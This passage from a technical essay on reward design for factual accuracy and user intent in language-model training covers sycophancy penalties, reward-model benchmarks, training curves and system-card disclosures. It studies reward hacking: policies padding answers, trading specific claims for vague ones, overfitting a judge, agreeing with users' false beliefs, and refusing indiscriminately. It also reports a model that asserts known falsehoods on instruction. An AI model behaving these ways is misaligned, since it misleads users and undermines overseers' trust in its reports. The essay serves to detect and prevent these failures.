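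CausalRM's resistance to the stock phrase "Sure, here is the response" is impressive, but the phrase is unrelated to false beliefs, since it can introduce a correction as easily as a falsehood. CausalRM learns what counts as quality from the raters' choices. If raters prefer responses that endorse a misconception, the endorsement helps predict their preference, and nothing in the method marks it as irrelevant. CausalRM therefore addresses a narrower problem than the reward in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, which checks a response's claims against evidence. A designer could use both, with CausalRM as the preference score.

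### Facts as a limit, or intent first

One position on the remedy is that facts should constrain intent: the policy should serve the user as well as it can without asserting falsehoods. Shapira and colleagues propose a narrow version, in which training may not make the policy agree with false beliefs more often than the reference model does. They prove that the smallest sufficient change is to subtract a penalty from agreeing responses to those prompts:

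penalty = β · log(m_agree / m_correct), or zero if that is negative

In the earlier example with β at 0.5, a penalty of 0.86 lowers the rate of agreement from 58% back to the reference model's 20%. The penalty does not lower the rate further, so any sycophancy in the reference model remains. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training, and it depends on detecting both the user's false belief and the model's agreement with it.

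The opposing position is that intent comes first, because it determines whether the user wants factual assertions. On this view, a verifier should not penalize a fantasy story for including a dragon. FLAME, by Lin and colleagues, followed this principle by applying factual training only to prompts that called for facts.

The constraint gives the right result for the false belief. Putting intent first is dangerous in that case, because an extractor can infer that the user wants confirmation and switch off the factuality check when it is needed. Putting intent first works better for the story, provided the system identifies the intent correctly, because a general limit on false statements would spoil it. Shapira and colleagues' narrower rule would also leave the story alone, since asking for a story set in 1890 doesn't express a belief about when the bridge opened.

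For persuasive writing, the reward should account for both the user's intent and factual accuracy. Someone who asks for a speech in favour of demolishing a bridge wants a one-sided case, so the reward shouldn't demand balance. But the audience will take a claim about cracks in the bridge's towers as fact, so that claim should have to pass the verifier.

The factuality constraint rules out telling the student that 1932 is correct, but it allows empty flattery, because "You should be proud of this essay" makes no factual claim to check. An intent signal therefore has to distinguish what would help the student from what would only please them, and thumbs ratings are poor evidence of the difference.

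When a question contains a false premise, a reward that evaluates only the response fails. The verifier also has to check the question's premises, and the intent checklist has to count a correction as addressing the question. Otherwise, if a user asks why an opening was delayed until 1932, the response "It opened in 1931, so there was no delay until 1932" loses marks for not explaining the delay.

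The most defensible design uses the user's intent to determine which statements the response presents as true, and then checks those statements against the facts, whatever the user wishes or believes. This is hard to enforce when fiction contains advice that a reader could follow. If a user asks for a story in which a pharmacist explains the right dose for a four-year-old, the pharmacist is invented, but a parent may act on the dose, so the verifier should check it.

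## Testing the reward before training and the model after it

A designer can find many of a reward's faults before training by using it to score responses of known quality. Other faults appear only once a policy optimises the reward, so the designer also has to monitor the run and test the finished model.

### Pairs that differ in one respect

Take a good answer to "Who was Ines Marlow?" and change one thing at a time.

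| Change | r_fact should | r_intent should |
|---|---|---|
| One date becomes wrong | Fall | Stay about the same |
| The answer becomes an equally accurate account of bridges in general | Stay about the same | Fall |
| The same claims take twice as many words | Stay about the same | Stay the same or fall |

The size of each change matters as well as its direction. If the wrong date lowers the total reward by 0.02 and the padding raises it by 0.05, a padded answer with a wrong date scores higher than a concise, correct one.

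Public benchmarks such as *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contain similar tests. In most of its tests, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. For the 475 factuality prompts, the team had language models write some answers normally and others with deliberate, subtle errors. The team kept an answer only if two models agreed on whether it was accurate. Another 495 prompts test focus. Their bad responses answer a slightly altered version of the prompt, so they don't address what the user asked.

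The scores of some leading models in 2025 varied a lot between the parts:

| | Factuality | Precise instructions | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 84.6% | 66.3% | 98.4% |
| LMUnit, 72 billion | 87.2% | 54.4% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge | 75.5% | 61.9% | 80.5% |

Even LMUnit chose an inaccurate answer for about one factuality prompt in eight. Errors that both labelling models overlooked don't lower a reward model's score, so these scores may be too high. RewardBench 2 also has no section where the answers differ only in length, so designers have to write those pairs themselves.

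One part covers questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3 points, "green" 1 and "brown" 0.5. It ranks both right answers above the wrong one, but the gap between red and green is four times the gap between green and brown, so training would mostly teach the policy to say "red".

Overall accuracy can also hide a judge's worst mistakes. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with known labels. It judged factual accuracy correctly 87% of the time, but it passed 11 of the 28 inaccurate responses and rejected only two of the 72 accurate ones. It also recognised only two of the 14 overlong responses. A policy trained against this judge could pad its responses and make plausible errors without being penalised.

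### Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small T5 language models with reward models of varying accuracy. The factuality reward models ranged in accuracy from 64% to 77%. For factuality, relevance and completeness, the best language models came from moderately accurate reward models.

This is weak evidence by itself. The experiment used one dataset and old, small models, and the reward model that graded factuality was only 77.8% accurate, barely better than the best one used in training. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) supports the general warning. It found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF.

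One explanation is that a reward model can give the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judge models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose scores on three benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 points. They used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The measured reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's performance kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

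The team then examined the judges' written reasons. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply but gives its bullet points as the reason. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Training Qwen3-14B only to give correct verdicts raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons to 46.9%. Rewarding it only when the verdict and the reason were both right raised accuracy to 76.3% and cut that share to 29.2%.

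Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and graded how well the judges' reasons matched them, so "unsound" partly means "different from Gemini's". Still, policies trained with the improved judges also did better. Testing a judge on pairs of responses that differ only in truth is an easy way to catch the same fault, because the judge can't pick the right response by its formatting.

A second explanation is that a reward model's scores may be too close together. Accuracy depends only on how the model ranks responses, so one that scores four answers 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 can be perfectly accurate and still give the policy very little to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the minimum training time for a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the reward's variance over the policy's own responses. Cutting the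 variance a thousandfold therefore makes this minimum ten times as long. GRPO counteracts this by dividing by the standard deviation, but this also magnifies noise.

Some reward model errors even help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified policy in which training strengthens a response in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. Suppose the policy gives a false answer 60% of the time, a half-right one 39% and a fully right one 1%, and their true values are 0, 0.5 and 1. The average is then 0.205. The product is 0.39 × 0.295 = 0.115 for the half-right answer and 0.01 × 0.795 = 0.008 for the fully right one, so the half-right answer gains about 14 times as fast and training may stall there. If the reward model wrongly gives the half-right answer 0, only the fully right answer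 gains.

An accuracy test would count that helpful mistake as a fault. Shang and colleagues designed versions of accuracy that account for how much each error affects the policy. These usually predicted RLHF results better, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

The reward model also has to suit the policy. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and results when the reward model picked the best of 16 responses. The scores predicted the results of PPO training much less well. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, while some top-scoring ones did badly because they came from a different line of models than the policy. The team recommends copying the recipe of a good reward model instead of using the finished model.

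General preference benchmarks may be the wrong test for r_intent. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, and reports that its scores track best-of-n and PPO results better than other benchmarks do.

Benchmarks cannot replace testing the reward on the policy it will train. A designer can sample 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts, select the response with the highest reward for each prompt, and have an independent verifier check the selected responses for accuracy. If they are no more accurate than the average response, there is little reason to start training. A reward that passes this test may still fail during training, because training will also produce responses that the original policy would almost never write.

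### Curves to watch during training

It is hard to tell from the total reward alone why it is rising, so a designer should plot each term separately, along with supported and unsupported claims per answer, length, abstention rate, KL divergence and win rate against the starting model. The designer should measure the win rate with prompts and a judge that are not used in training.

Plotting the numbers of supported and unsupported claims separately shows why precision is rising. With Binary RAR, unsupported claims fell sharply while supported ones held steady, which is the desired result. If both fall together, the policy is just making fewer claims. If supported claims rise while the win rate falls, the policy is probably adding true but irrelevant material.

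Answer length is most informative when compared with the number of claims. If answers get longer but contain no more claims, the judge is probably rewarding padding. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a run in which scores from a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to rise through longer outputs, while lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

Abstention needs a similar comparison. A rise in abstention is good if it mostly replaces wrong answers, but if right answers fall about as fast as wrong ones, the policy is refusing indiscriminately. A sudden jump in KL divergence means that the policy has started behaving in a new way, and someone should read a sample of responses before the run continues.

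These curves are most useful with a stopping rule fixed in advance. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped a Binary RAR run if any of ten benchmarks of general ability fell by more than 10%. If that means 10% of the starting score, the rule allows a smaller drop in points where scores start lower. Their 8-billion-parameter model could then lose 1.9 points on Arena-Hard, where it started at 18.7, and 9.3 points on GSM8K, where it started at 92.8. The rule also needs a limit for coverage, which none of the ten benchmarks measures directly.

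Autorubric's training run shows why a rule is needed. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 321 prompts, using checklist scores from Gemini 3 Flash as the reward. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell to 0.793 and then 0.698. On 81 validation prompts, the score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 by step 25, then fell to 0.629 by step 45.

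The measured reward fell too, so this wasn't ordinary over-optimisation. KL divergence stayed below 0.003 and showed no sign of a problem. But entropy, which measures how varied the policy's word choices are, fell from 1.0 to 0.3, and average length fell from 1,158 tokens to 782 before climbing to 1,452. Such a large drop in entropy is hard to reconcile with so little KL divergence, so the KL curve may not have captured how far the policy had moved.

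The team chose the checkpoint from step 25 using the same 81 prompts on which it reported results. The best of ten checkpoints probably scores well partly by luck, as the team acknowledges. A designer needs a third set of prompts that isn't used until the checkpoint has been chosen.

### Testing the finished model

A policy can overfit to the verifier and judge used in training, so the final test should use different ones. When GPT-5.4-mini graded the Autorubric policy, the gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023, which could easily be chance. The number of perfect scores rose from 21 to 30 under Gemini but only from 25 to 26 under GPT-5.4-mini. The GPT-5.4-mini test also used newly generated responses, so the change of judge may not explain the whole difference.

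As a precaution, the two main studies of factual rewards used different graders for training and testing. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained with a Qwen verifier and tested with GPT-4.1 models. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues switched judges and verifiers, but both verifiers followed the VeriScore procedure, and the researchers acknowledge that the policy may have adapted to that procedure's quirks.

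Factual precision should always appear next to coverage, preferably measured with a checklist.

Win rates need a correction for length because judges tend to favour longer answers. A length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. This removes an unfair advantage when a policy's answers have grown, but it may hide a real loss of content when they have shrunk, so both rates are worth reporting. For Binary RAR's 8-billion-parameter model, the length-controlled rate fell by less than a point and the plain rate by 0.1 points.

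If a model answers fewer short questions correctly after training, it may have become more cautious or it may have lost knowledge. Repeating the questions without allowing the model to abstain helps distinguish the two. The 8-billion-parameter Binary RAR model kept its accuracy when it had to answer. The 4-billion-parameter model stayed at 16.4% on PopQA but fell from 44.2% to 42.6% on GPQA, a small drop that could be noise.

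Tests should also include tasks unlike the training prompts, such as creative writing, code and conversations where the user holds a false belief. The Autorubric policy did at least as well as before on eight of nine instruction types in IFEval, though the overall gain was not statistically significant.

Few of these studies had people fact-check the finished model's responses. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues skipped this because of the cost, citing the 2023 estimate of $4 per response. At that price, checking 200 responses from each of two models would cost $1,600, which seems affordable for a project whose training verifier ran on 32 high-end GPUs. The check would show whether the automatic verifier's errors had changed as the policy learned. Live tests with users, like Meta's, can't replace human fact-checking because users often don't notice false claims.

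### What developers disclose

Developers report some of these measurements in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 states that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. The card also states that Mythos 5.1 is more willing than recent Claude models to assert claims it knows to be false when it is asked to in a system prompt and judges the harm to be low.

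*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for the earlier Mythos Preview, lists 12.1% of the model's answers on a multilingual factual test as wrong and 55.2% as "Unsure". The model also rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Those rates can't be compared with the ones in earlier cards because Anthropic had made the false-premise test harder.

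OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven points about safety, including cyberattacks, jailbreaks, alignment and monitoring, but none is about factual accuracy. Its training section describes using reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, but does not mention a reward for factuality.

AIgazine reports secondhand that GPT-5.2 Thinking, an earlier OpenAI model, made errors in 0.8% of its claims and at least one major error in 5.8% of its responses. An AI grader with web access produced these figures. The second rate is about seven times the first, so a "hallucination rate" is hard to interpret unless it is clear whether it counts claims or responses.

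Rates like these describe how a finished model behaves, but outsiders can't tell from them whether a factual reward, better pretraining or a different threshold for abstaining was responsible. For that, they would need to know the reward and its weights, which verifier was used, and how the model performed when trained without the factual term.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
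|---|---|---|
| Padding raises the reward in paired tests | The judge or reward model favours length | Train it on pairs matched for length, then repeat the test |
| The reward model scores well on benchmarks but the policy gets worse | Right verdicts for wrong reasons, or a poor match with the policy | Check its reasons; retrain it from the policy's own line of models |
| The factual reward hardly changes | Nearly every response in a group gets the same score | Use prompts of medium difficulty and larger groups |
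| Precision rises but supported claims fall | Short answers are safer | Add a coverage checklist or raise β |
| Supported claims rise but the win rate falls | True but irrelevant filler | Add a relevance term or a gate on intent |
| Specific claims give way to vague ones | The verifier passes vague claims more easily | Test it on vague and specific pairs; require specifics in the checklist |
| Right answers fall, but not when the model must guess | The penalty for wrong answers is too high for the intended use | Lower λ |
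| Right answers fall even when the model must guess | Training has damaged knowledge | Return to an earlier checkpoint; raise β |
| Training and validation scores both fall late in the run | Unstable training or too many passes through the data | Stop near the validation peak and confirm on fresh prompts |
| The gain shrinks under a second judge | The policy has learned the first judge's tastes | Train with several judges; have people check a sample |
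| The model accepts users' false beliefs | User ratings or checklist items reward agreement | Remove those items and verify the premises of questions |
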